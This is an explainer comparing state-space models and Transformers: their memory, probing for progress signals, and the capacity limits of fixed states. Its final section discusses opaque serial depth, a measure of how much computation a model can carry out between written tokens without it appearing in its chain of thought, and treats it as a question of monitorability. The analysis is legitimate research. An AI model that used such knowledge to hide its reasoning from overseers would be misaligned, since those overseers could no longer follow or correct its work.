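# How state-space models and Transformers represent progress through a computation

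## How the two architectures carry the past, and what counts as progress

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it needs a record of the text so far, which most current designs keep in one of two ways. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), stores an entry for every past token and computes over all the entries at each step. A state-space model (SSM) keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, and updates it at each token by a rule that is linear in the previous state. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the best-known SSM.

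Many models now write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer and can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) points out that users cannot easily tell how long they will have to wait. If the numbers inside the model carry an estimate of how much work remains, a researcher could in principle read and display it. Noon (2026), in *Architectural Proprioception in State Space Models*, gives a reason to expect such an estimate in SSMs in particular. He argues that when a model is trained under pressure to be brief, a state of bounded size has to encode closeness to the answer because it has no room for a list of the tokens seen. Whether that is right depends on what each architecture stores, where a researcher looks, and what "progress" means.

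### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Both architectures turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and send the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum at one token position the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, including an end-of-sequence token that stops the output.

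The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has a width of 512. Its layers contain an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Mamba combines both functions in a single repeated block, with the same kind of additive connection around each block.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the residual stream as local to each token and the recurrent state as a compression of all the text up to that point. Any information a model uses from earlier positions has to enter the current residual stream through some form of memory, and the two architectures use different kinds.

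### Attention and its cache

An attention layer computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position $t$: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far and returns a weighted sum of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

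Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the output is nearly a copy of the value at that position, however far back it is. A layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and joins their outputs.

Past keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows by the same amount with every token, and Gu and Dao take it as a sign that attention does not compress its context at all.

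### The selective state-space update

An SSM layer handles each channel (each coordinate of its input vector) separately. For one channel, write $x_t$ for the input at token $t$ and $h_t$ for a vector of $N$ state numbers. Mamba then computes

$$h_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

and reads the channel's output from the new state as

$$y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

The matrix $A$ is diagonal with negative entries and stays fixed after training. The step size $\Delta_t$ is positive and depends on the current token. So $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ multiplies each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its old value that the layer keeps. A large $\Delta_t$ erases most of the state and writes the current input strongly, while a $\Delta_t$ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. $B_t$ sets how the input spreads over the $N$ numbers, and $C_t$ sets which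 combination of them the layer reads out. Both also depend on the current token. SSMs with this dependence are called "selective". Earlier SSMs applied the same constants at every step, so they could not skip an irrelevant word.

Gu and Dao start training with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1 and with the entries of $A$ at −1, −2, −3 and so on. The slowest-decaying number in a channel then takes between 7 and 693 tokens to lose half its old content, depending on the step size. The sixteenth number decays sixteen times as fast. A single channel therefore holds sums over several stretches of the past at once, at least at the start of training.

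The released code computes the equation above. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Mamba paper states a slightly different rule for the input term. The two rules nearly agree for small step sizes. The Mamba-3 model adds a term for the previous token's input and makes the state complex-valued, so that its numbers can rotate as well as shrink.

Writing out the recurrence shows how close the two memories are:

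$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_t^{\top} \exp\!\Big(A \sum_{j=i+1}^{t} \Delta_j\Big)\, \Delta_i B_i\, x_i$$

This is also a weighted sum over the past, with $C_t$ acting as the query, $B_i$ as the key and a decay factor replacing the softmax. Attention keeps the values separate until the query arrives, whereas an SSM has already combined them by then, so a later readout can separate only as much as $N$ numbers per channel can keep distinct. In exchange, the computation per token stays constant, and because the update rule is linear in $h$, hardware can evaluate it over a whole text in parallel.

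### The gated delta rule and hybrid models

Newer recurrent layers often arrange the state as a matrix $S$ that associates keys with values. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, weakens all of these associations at the same rate, so it cannot drop one and keep the rest. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a targeted edit. In the notation of Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, the gated delta rule is

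$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the entire state. The layer also finds the value that the state currently returns for key $k_t$, removes a share of it set by the gate $\beta_t$, and writes the same share of the new value. With a key of length one, $\beta_t = 1$ replaces the old value completely and $\beta_t = 0$ leaves it unchanged. This looks well suited to tasks such as keeping a running total, where each new figure must replace the old one. The state can still hold only as many non-interfering keys as its key dimension allows, and beyond that, as Yang and colleagues put it, "memory collisions" are inevitable.

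The rule is linear in $S_{t-1}$, so layers that use it count as SSMs in the broad sense defined at the start, although their designers usually classify them as linear attention. *Gated DeltaNet-2* extends the rule with separate gates for erasing and writing in each channel.

A hybrid model combines recurrence with attention. Hybrids use attention to improve recall, because recurrent layers are efficient on long texts but weaker at retrieving exact details, according to *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures. Most hybrids alternate whole layers, with one attention layer after several recurrent ones. Others divide a single layer, for example by using attention in some heads and recurrence in the rest. One model of about a billion parameters in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) has two attention layers and eleven SSM layers. The best ratio of attention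 to recurrent layers is unsettled, and *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) studies how the ratio affects recall separately from general language modelling. Several large released models are hybrids, so a single model often has both a fixed state and a growing cache.

### How large the two memories are

An SSM layer of width 512 with 16 state numbers per channel, the dimensions that Noon used, has a recurrent state of 512 × 16 = 8,192 numbers, however many tokens it has processed. An attention layer of the same width, with 8 heads of 64 numbers each as in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, adds 512 key numbers and 512 value numbers to its cache for each token, 1,024 in all. The cache is the same size as the SSM state after eight tokens and 2,000 times larger at the end of a 16,000-token chain of thought.

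In real models the crossover comes later, but the cache still outgrows the state. Mamba blocks double the width internally, which doubles the state to 16,384 numbers. Gu and Dao also use two such blocks where a Transformer has one attention part and one feed-forward part, so a fairer comparison would be 32,768 numbers against 1,024 per token, and the cache would overtake the state at the 33rd token. Many Transformers also let several query heads share one set of keys and values, which cuts the cache by a factor of about four.

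A fixed-size state can still be large. In gated-delta models, each head's state holds $d_k \times d_v$ numbers, and a server needs a separate state for every conversation. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a standard deployment of the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, at 70 simultaneous requests, the reserved states took up more memory than the model's weights.

### Three places to read

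Researchers usually read a model's internals with a linear probe. They run the frozen model on many texts, save some of its internal values, and train a linear classifier or regression to predict a quantity from them. The three obvious sources for these values are the recurrent state, the KV cache and the residual stream. An SSM has a recurrent state and a residual stream, a Transformer has a KV cache and a residual stream, and a hybrid has all three.

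The recurrent state and the residual stream are not interchangeable. In the SSM layer of the size example, the readout $C_t^{\top} h_t$ reduces 16 state numbers per channel to one, so at each token the residual stream receives 512 numbers computed from a state of 8,192. A quantity can stay in the state for hundreds of tokens without appearing in the stream. Wang and Reid found such a gap in Mamba-2. They looked for intermediate results that they knew the model needed, such as the value of a bracket in an arithmetic expression, and scored from 0 to 1 how reliably they could recover them from each location. On order-of-operations problems, the recurrent state scored 0.795 and the residual stream 0.460. For a hybrid model, they call their combined reading of state and stream incomplete because it leaves out the KV cache.

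Even the sign of a result can depend on where in the model it is measured. Noon gave small models a halt head, an extra output meant to signal that the computation is complete, and correlated its confidence with the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the model's internal numbers. In an SSM trained only on next-token prediction, the correlation was −0.76 for the recurrent state and +0.27 for the full-width vector. The halt head in that model was untrained, so neither figure is evidence about progress.

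The vocabulary makes this worse, because the literature uses "hidden state" for all of these. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a KV cache, a linear-attention matrix and a recurrent vector. In work on probing, it typically means the residual stream, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues, for example, probe residual-stream vectors, one per token and layer. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026), the term means the recurrent state. Two papers can therefore both report that progress is "in the hidden states" after measuring different objects.

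The hidden states that software reports for the two architectures are not directly comparable. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that a Mamba block returns its own output and the accumulated stream as separate items. Someone who saves only the second item gets the stream as it stood one block earlier, which is a relative difference of 31% in the middle of the stack and over 90% at either end. In common Transformer code, the last reported hidden state has already passed through a final normalisation.

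The number of inputs to a probe also matters, because more inputs give it more ways to fit its training data. A probe on the example state has 8,192 inputs, while a probe on the stream has 512. One remedy is Wang and Reid's control, which shuffles the state's coordinates, keeping the number of inputs but destroying their meaning. The cache is harder to probe because its size changes with every token, so a probe with a fixed number of inputs cannot take all of it as input.

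### What "progress" means

The definition comes from search algorithms, where progress is the number of nodes a search has expanded so far divided by the number it will have expanded when it finishes. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues carried it over to reasoning text. After $k$ tokens,

$$\text{progress} = \frac{k}{k + \mathbb{E}[\text{remaining length}]}$$

The expectation is over the continuations that the model itself might generate from this point. If it has written 3,000 tokens and would write 1,000 more on average, progress is 0.75. An accurate progress indicator must sometimes decrease. If the model finds an error 100 tokens later and the expected remainder rises to 5,000, progress drops to 3,100 / 8,100, or 0.38.

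Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so in practice researchers take one finished trace of length $m$ and label token $k$ with $k/m$. This label never falls as the trace proceeds, and it depends on which continuation the model happened to sample. If a model at token 1,000 is equally likely to write 500 or 4,000 more tokens, the label is either 0.67 or 0.20. These average to 0.43, while the definition gives 1,000 / 3,250, or 0.31. The average label is never below the defined value, because $k/m$ is a convex function of the remaining length. Some of a probe's error is therefore noise in its labels, and this noise is greatest where the remaining length is most uncertain.

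Progress is easy to confuse with several other quantities. Suppose a model is adding ten numbers in order and has added four. It has taken four steps and has six left, so its progress is 0.4. The intermediate result is the sum so far. The probability that the final answer will be correct is a separate quantity. A mistake on the third number makes the sum wrong and a correct final answer unlikely, but it doesn't change progress.

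Elapsed and remaining steps are usually correlated, which makes it hard to tell which of them a probe has found. Dräger studied a task that separates them. A small network reads eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times, and it must stop after the last copy. A network that has finished two of four copies has taken 16 steps and has 16 left. A network that has finished one of three copies also has 16 steps left but has taken only 8, so its progress is one third rather than one half.

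The same work gives remaining steps an exact meaning. Let $m(h)$ be the score of the end token minus the best score of any other token when the state is $h$, and let $F$ be the network's update. The number of steps left is

$$\tau(h) = \min\{u \ge 0 : m(F^u(h)) > 0\}$$

which is the number of updates until the end token first wins. In this task the network receives no input while it copies, so the current state fixes $\tau$ completely. A language model samples a token and takes it back in as input, and so from any given point it has a whole distribution of stopping times. That is why the definition of progress needs an expectation.

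A model's signal that it has finished can persist after its running result has degraded. *PAR* (2026) trains models that track a changing state over a variable number of iterations, with a readout that indicates whether they have finished. The readout jumps from near zero to near one when the last step is done and stays there, but the answer remains readable for only a few more iterations before it degrades. Probes for the answer and for completion would therefore give quite different results on the same run.

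Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that one can predict from a model's internals, before the chain of thought ends, whether it will reach the right answer. Hard problems probably produce both longer chains of thought and more errors, so a probe for correctness could pick up some information about length even if the model doesn't represent progress.

### Four tests for a progress indicator

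A number that rises as the text goes on is easy to find and proves little. Before anyone relies on an internal signal as a measure of progress, it should pass four tests:

1. A probe can decode it from the model's internal numbers.
2. It predicts progress better than position in the text does.
3. It holds on lengths and tasks that the probe has not seen.
4. The model itself uses it.

Decoding is the easiest to check. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. They used only linear probes because a more powerful probe might work out the answer itself, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the model.

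Comparing a progress signal with position matters because position alone can predict much of the progress through a trace. A position baseline divides the number of tokens so far, $k$, by a typical length for the task, such as the mean or median. If traces average 8,000 tokens, the baseline gives 0.25 at token 2,000, whatever the trace contains. If a trace ends at token 4,000, the correct value is 0.5, and getting it requires information about that particular problem. The original Transformer adds an encoding of position to every token vector, so a probe on its residual stream can recover the number of elapsed steps whether or not the model represents anything about the end. A stricter comparison holds $k$ fixed and tests whether, among traces that have all reached token 2,000, the signal ranks those about to finish above those with a long way to go.

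Position also explains why new lengths are a demanding test. A probe may have learned only that token 8,000 tends to fall about halfway through a trace, a rule that fails on traces of 30,000 tokens. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues held out every trace above 16,000 tokens to test this, and all of their probes were less accurate on those traces. In a separate experiment, they trained models to write out their own progress estimates and moved from mathematics to new tasks, logic and spatial puzzles. A position rule will still look accurate on a new task if the traces have familiar lengths, so it makes sense to vary length and task separately.

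Use by the model is the hardest to establish, because a probe shows only that information is available, not that later computation uses it. A common experiment deletes the direction that the probe found, runs the model on what is left and looks for a drop in performance. Jiang shows why this fails with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a model stores a quantity $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second copy without loss. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and is unchanged if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needed $y$, because the second copy is still there. Trained networks behave in the same way. In a small Transformer that tracked bracket depth, a refitted probe scored 1.000 both before and after the deletion.

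Erasure, the stronger version, removes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then runs the model on what remains. Deleting many directions harms the model regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compares the loss with that from deleting the same number of random directions. A quantity stored in a nonlinear form can still survive erasure.

A more direct way to test for a progress signal is to change it and predict what the model will do. Dräger edited the state of small recurrent networks between two copies to match the state of a network with one fewer copy to go. On new sequences, the otherwise unchanged networks stopped exactly one copy early, with every symbol correct, in 94.4% of cases. Such an edit goes further than erasure because it tests for a particular number of remaining steps. But the experimenter must know in advance what the state should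 look like with less work left, which is simple for a copying task and much harder for a proof.

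## Theory: what a fixed-size state and a growing cache can store about progress

Noon argues that a bounded state has to encode closeness to the answer. More generally, a memory that must drop detail should keep what helps predict the rest of the output. The amount of work left is a good candidate because it affects when the end-of-sequence token becomes likely. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention removes any built-in pressure to summarise the past, since the model can look up old tokens.

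The compression argument makes one claim about what a memory contains and another about how easily someone can read it. The first holds for both architectures.

### Both memories determine the remaining steps

Write $M_t$ for everything an SSM carries forward after $t$ tokens. That includes the recurrent states of all its layers and also a small buffer in each layer, because Mamba-2 applies a short convolution to the last four token vectors, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Stuffed Mamba* (2024). When the next token $w_{t+1}$ arrives, the network computes its new memory and a probability distribution $p_{t+2}$ for the token after that:

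$$(M_{t+1},\; p_{t+2}) = F(M_t,\, w_{t+1})$$

The function $F$ depends only on the trained weights. Drawing a token from $p_{t+2}$ and feeding it back in gives the next memory and the next distribution, and so on until the end token. So $M_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ together fix the probability of every possible continuation. The number of remaining steps $R$ is the length of the continuation, and therefore

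$$P(R = r \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t+1}) = P(R = r \mid M_t,\, w_{t+1})$$

as long as the sampling settings stay the same. The derivation works equally well for a Transformer if $M_t$ stands for the keys and values in all layers.

Both memories are sufficient in the statistical sense, which means that once $M_t$ and the next token are known, the earlier text does not improve a prediction of $R$. Teoh and colleagues call a summary of the past a "belief state" if it is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. Their definition concerns the text a model learns from, whereas progress concerns the model's own continuations, for which the full memory is sufficient by construction.

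A state-space model's state and a Transformer's cache differ mainly in size, growth and location. The growing cache is harder to probe, but its length gives the exact number of elapsed steps. A fixed-size state stored at finite precision has finitely many configurations, so some texts of different lengths must end in the same one. Those texts have the same distribution of remaining steps, even though their progress differs. This matters little in practice, because anyone running the model can count the tokens.

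### Why sufficient information can be unreadable

Given the model's weights, the text so far is also sufficient to determine how many steps remain, but it doesn't show that number directly. Computing it may require running the model to the end.

Suppose a model writes out a sequence of whole numbers, halving each even number and replacing each odd number $n$ with $3n + 1$, until it reaches 1. The current number determines how many steps remain. Reaching 1 takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27, and 18 from 28. A state could store the current number perfectly in a single coordinate, but a linear probe on that coordinate would predict the remaining steps very badly, and making the memory smaller would not improve the prediction.

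The compression argument therefore holds only if the model also estimates in advance how much of the computation remains and stores that estimate. Training on next-token prediction rewards this only where the estimate improves some prediction. In the number sequence it never does, because the rule "stop after writing 1" gives perfect predictions without a countdown. An estimate is more useful when a model has limited room for its output and must, for example, choose a shorter method to fit.

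### Why one residual-stream vector may not be enough

Most probes take a single residual-stream vector as input. In both architectures, the vector after the last layer is used only to compute scores for the next token, because later positions use keys, values and recurrent states computed earlier in the stack. If a model has to write the same word 5 more times or 500 more times, the next token is the same, so the final vectors could be identical.

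Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found a case of this kind in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small Transformers on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. For each sequence they computed the ideal belief state, which is the set of probabilities a perfect observer would assign to the hidden states, and fitted a linear map to it from the residual stream. For a process with three hidden states, the map closely recovered the belief states from the final layer. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map could not recover these belief states from the final layer alone, but it could from all layers joined together. Distances between the recovered states matched the ideal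 distances closely ($R^2 = 0.95$), while differences in next-token predictions explained them poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$).

So Transformers can form a compact summary of the past even when no bounded state forces them to, at least on processes this small, but they don't always do so. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) reports that neither ordinary forward training nor training to predict several tokens at once produced a compact belief state. Its model, which adds an encoder that reads backwards and an objective of predicting the previous token, did produce one.

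Teoh and colleagues use a simpler method to encourage a compact state. They train a Transformer so that a small network can predict its next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. If this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the final vector must be a belief state, because repeating the two predictions generates the entire future. The architecture stays the same, so compactness depends partly on the training objective. Even with perfect predictions, a *linear* probe is not guaranteed to recover the remaining steps from the vector.

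In pretrained models, the last token's vector holds less of the earlier text as the context grows. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, trained linear probes to identify the relevant document or key-value pair from that vector. When the context grew from 300 to 2,000 tokens, last-layer accuracy fell from 95.9% to 60.9% in the Transformer Pythia-2.8B and from 93.0% to 41.7% in Mamba-2.8B. Some of that decline occurred because longer contexts contained more items to choose from. At 2,000 tokens, accuracy at the best intermediate layer was higher than at the last layer by about 15 points in Pythia and 14 in Mamba.

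### Three toy counters

Counting the steps taken so far is about the simplest thing a progress signal could require, and the form of the memory already matters here. Take a recurrent number that loses a tenth of its value at each step and then gains one, starting from zero:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 1 = 10\,(1 - 0.9^t)$$

A simple fixed-size state can count steps by starting at zero, then multiplying itself by 0.9 and adding 1 at each step. Its value is 8.78 at step 20 and 9.85 at step 40. With exact arithmetic, one could still recover the step number $t$ from this value. But the gap between consecutive values shrinks as $0.9^t$, and computers store numbers with limited precision. Between 8 and 16, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a millionth apart, so from step 132 onwards the gap is smaller than that spacing. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, where the spacing is 1/16, this happens from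 step 27.

A state that rotates instead of decaying never settles. If it turns by one thirtieth of a circle per step, it gives the step count modulo 30, so steps 10 and 40 look the same. Adding a second rotation with a period of 7 would extend the range to 210 steps. Small recurrent networks can learn to use rotation to time when they stop. A linear probe would have trouble reading the step count, though, because both coordinates of a rotation rise and fall during each turn.

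Attention can count by averaging. If a head gives equal weight to every token so far, and the value is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else, its output at step $t$ is $1/t$. Outputs at consecutive steps differ by $1/(t(t+1))$. This difference shrinks much more slowly than $0.9^t$, but it is only about a millionth at step 1,000.

| Step | Decaying state | Rotating state, position on a dial of 30 | Uniform attention |
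|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 9.85 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 80 | 9.998 | 20 | 0.0125 |

Real SSMs can do better than the decaying example. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found heads that kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. Given a steady input, such a head's state would grow almost linearly with the number of tokens over that range. However, 8,000 tokens was the training length, and beyond it the mean and variance of some heads' states changed sharply. A probe calibrated on shorter texts could easily fail on longer ones.

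All these counters measure elapsed steps. To compute how many steps remain, a model also needs the total, which it must either find in the problem or estimate.

### What a fixed state cannot hold

For exact detail, a bounded state has a hard limit. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derived it for the task of copying a random string. Once the string has ended, the copy depends only on the state. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ configurations and can lead to at most $2^b$ different copies. With an alphabet of $D$ symbols there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$, so

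$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

This holds for any update rule, linear or not. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for roughly 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

The same paper constructs a two-layer Transformer that copies far longer strings. At each step, the model finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier in the string and outputs the token that followed. It makes mistakes only when a short sequence repeats. Its cache grows in proportion to the string's length, and the bound shows that any model would need nearly that much memory.

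A count of the remaining steps takes very little memory by comparison. Fourteen bits can distinguish 16,000 values, so either architecture has enough capacity to store an estimate. SSMs also do well when a task needs only a small summary. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short key in a string and output what followed it. When the key came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, Mamba needed to remember only the key, and it generalised perfectly.

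A trained model may not store a quantity even when its state has room for it. Pretrained Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not copy 300-token strings of shuffled words, although the larger ones had enough bits in their states. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) investigated the cause in two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They named a person at the start of the prompt and then listed a phone book, so the models had to keep only one number. Accuracy still fell as the list grew. Visibly flagging the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long lists.

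The order of the layers explains this. Each layer uses a token's current vector to set how strongly it writes that token into its state. Without the flag, a probe on this vector could not reliably identify the relevant entry until almost ten layers in, and the step sizes $\Delta_t$, which control writing, reflected the entry's relevance even later. By then, many of the layers that matter for retrieval had already updated their states. When Yarden and colleagues replaced the step sizes at just the ten digits of the number with those from the flagged run, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. A progress signal could have the same problem. Whether a sentence completes a proof or only a minor lemma depends on distant context, and the early layers may update their states before that context reaches the token's vector.

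### When compression binds

The compression argument applies only if the text contains more information than the state can hold. Noon tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 2 to 8 bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 508 such strings, so 9 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A verbatim record of the longest worked solution, about 66 characters from a set of 24, takes about 300 bits. The smallest state in his experiments has 8 numbers per channel, 512 channels and 6 layers, or 24,576 numbers. Even if each number held only one usable bit, the state could store that record 80 times over, so it had room for both the tokens and an encoding of closeness to the answer.

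Noon also varied the state from 8 to 64 numbers per channel. The link between the halting signal and the state was already near its maximum at 16 numbers, with diminishing returns above that. If a shortage of memory produced the signal, a larger state should have weakened the link. He concludes that the bottleneck is the training loss, not the capacity of the state. The signal may well be real, but a shortage of memory is a poor explanation for it on this task.

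Ordinary language modelling can also leave spare capacity in the state. Chen and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 model on sequences of 512 tokens and tested it at intervals. Early in training, it recalled recent tokens and forgot older ones. As training continued on text that fitted in the state, the model became less selective and retained more, which improved recall within 512 tokens but damaged it beyond that length.

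They then varied state size and training length to find when models learn to forget. A model passed if its prediction error stayed under control on texts of a million tokens. The required training length rose by about 5,200 tokens for every additional million numbers in the state. By that formula, training on 8,000-token texts would force only models with fewer than about 2.4 million numbers in their state to learn to forget, and the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 has 19.3 million. A long chain of thought could strain the capacity of a small state, but a short exercise would not.

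Individual heads fill up much sooner than the whole model, which has many of them. In Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model studied in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each recurrent head stores its state in a 128 × 128 matrix. Each token adds at most one to the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in it. The rank cannot exceed 128, so after 128 tokens a head can no longer give each new token its own direction.

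### How much of the state trained models use

A model's nominal state size is a poor guide to how much memory it uses. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, treat a layer as a matrix that maps inputs to outputs, and measure memory use by the rank of the part that maps past inputs to future outputs. This rank is a lower bound on the number of state variables that any equivalent recurrence would need. On recall tasks, it tracked accuracy much better than nominal state size. When the task was easy and the state large, training did not push models to use more memory than they did at initialisation. Some models also failed hard tasks while leaving much of their state unused.

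In Qwen3-Next, the recurrent heads with low-rank states matter more than those with high-rank states. About half of the heads approach the maximum rank and the rest stay far below it, and each head stays in the same group on different kinds of text. When Sun and colleagues removed the high-rank heads from the instruction-tuned version, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 68.8%. Removing the low-rank heads instead cut it to 25.0%. Every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions, so the smaller drop may be only two questions. The larger drop is hard to dismiss and fits the idea that useful summaries are compact, but rank alone cannot show whether any of those summaries concern progress.

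Recurrent states also have spare capacity in their numerical precision. Yao and colleagues stored the recurrent states of Qwen3.8-27B with about 6.4 bits per number instead of 32, and average accuracy on seven long-generation benchmarks stayed at 80.6%. They had to allocate the bits carefully, since uniform 4-bit rounding reduced accuracy to 12.7%. Under uniform 6-bit rounding, heads with longer memories tended to accumulate larger errors, and a slow step counter would have to use such heads.

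Part of a recurrent state can seem unnecessary on one test but be needed for another. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, halved the recurrent state of a purely recurrent model with 1.3 billion parameters and then briefly fine-tuned the model. Its average score on standard language tasks fell only from 59.4% to 58.0%, but its accuracy at finding a fact in a 4,000-token text fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. The hybrid Qwen3.5 9B scored 100% on the same retrieval test before and after losing half of its recurrent state. Nazari and Rusch suggest that its attention layers preserve a separate path to distant tokens. If so, a hybrid could also use its cache to store the information it needs to estimate how much work remains, and a probe on the recurrent state would miss that information.

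## Theory: how much computation can happen between written tokens

A state large enough to hold a running result helps only if the network can also compute that result. How much a network can compute between written tokens also determines how much of its progress a reader can see. If it has to write out the steps of any long calculation, the text shows roughly how far the calculation has got. But a network that can run a long calculation internally may write nothing about it before the answer, so a reader would have to examine its internal state to follow the work.

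In a Transformer, a calculation that starts in one layer can only continue in a higher one. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but each step also moves it up a layer. After the last layer, the calculation can continue only through a written token, which becomes input to the first layer. In a recurrent layer, a calculation can also continue in the same layer at the next token, because the layer's state at one token feeds into its state at the next.

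### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this difference. It treats the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function to one. Some points in the circuit, usually the written tokens, count as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path that does not pass through an interpretable point. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, every network would have a low depth, because a giant lookup table could compute the same function in few steps.

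Depth grows slowly with a model's width because operations on the same level run in parallel. Adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 levels, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$.

Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the width and $T$ the number of tokens. In a Transformer, an opaque path covers a single pass through the layers. In each layer it crosses some sums over the width and, in attention, a sum over the tokens, so the depth is

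$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

In a recurrent network, a path can also run along the text inside a layer. It takes at most $L$ steps up and $T$ steps to the right, and each step has depth $O(\log D)$. The bound becomes

$$O\big((L + T)\log D\big)$$

For 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, these expressions come to 1,392 and 1,573,440, ignoring constants. By this estimate, a recurrent network could do about a thousand times as much serial work between written tokens as a Transformer. That may be right for some recurrent networks, but it is far too high for state-space models.

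### Why a linear recurrence is shallow

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, rates Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable Transformer. Software usually runs Mamba one token at a time when generating text, but the same computation can also be done in parallel.

Take one number in the state and write its update as $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. In Mamba, $a_t$ is the decay factor $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $b_t$ is the new input $\Delta_t B_t x_t$. Both depend on the vectors that enter the layer, and neither depends on the layer's own state. The layer can therefore compute every $a_t$ and $b_t$ before it knows any $h_t$. Applying two updates in a row gives

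$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = a_1 a_2\, h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

which is a single update of the same form:

$$(a_1, b_1)\ \text{then}\ (a_2, b_2) = (a_1 a_2,\; a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

Suppose a state starts at 0, and each of four steps halves it and then adds an input. If the inputs are 1, 2, 0 and 4, computing the steps in order gives 1, 2.5, 1.25 and 4.625. The steps can also be combined in parallel, using a pair (a, b) to mean "multiply the state by a, then add b". The first two steps combine into (0.25, 2.5) while the last two combine into (0.25, 4). Combining those pairs gives (0.0625, 4.625), and applying this to 0 gives 4.625 again.

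The grouping does not affect the result, so a computer can merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 131,072 tokens needs 17 rounds, because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. This procedure, called the parallel scan, can also produce the state at every position in 17 rounds, with more arithmetic. Each round needs a multiplication and then an addition, so the scan takes about 34 levels per layer instead of a number that grows with every token.

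The shortcut requires a linear update. If the update were $h_t = \tanh(a_t h_{t-1} + b_t)$, two steps would give one tanh inside another, and no single update of that form can replace them.

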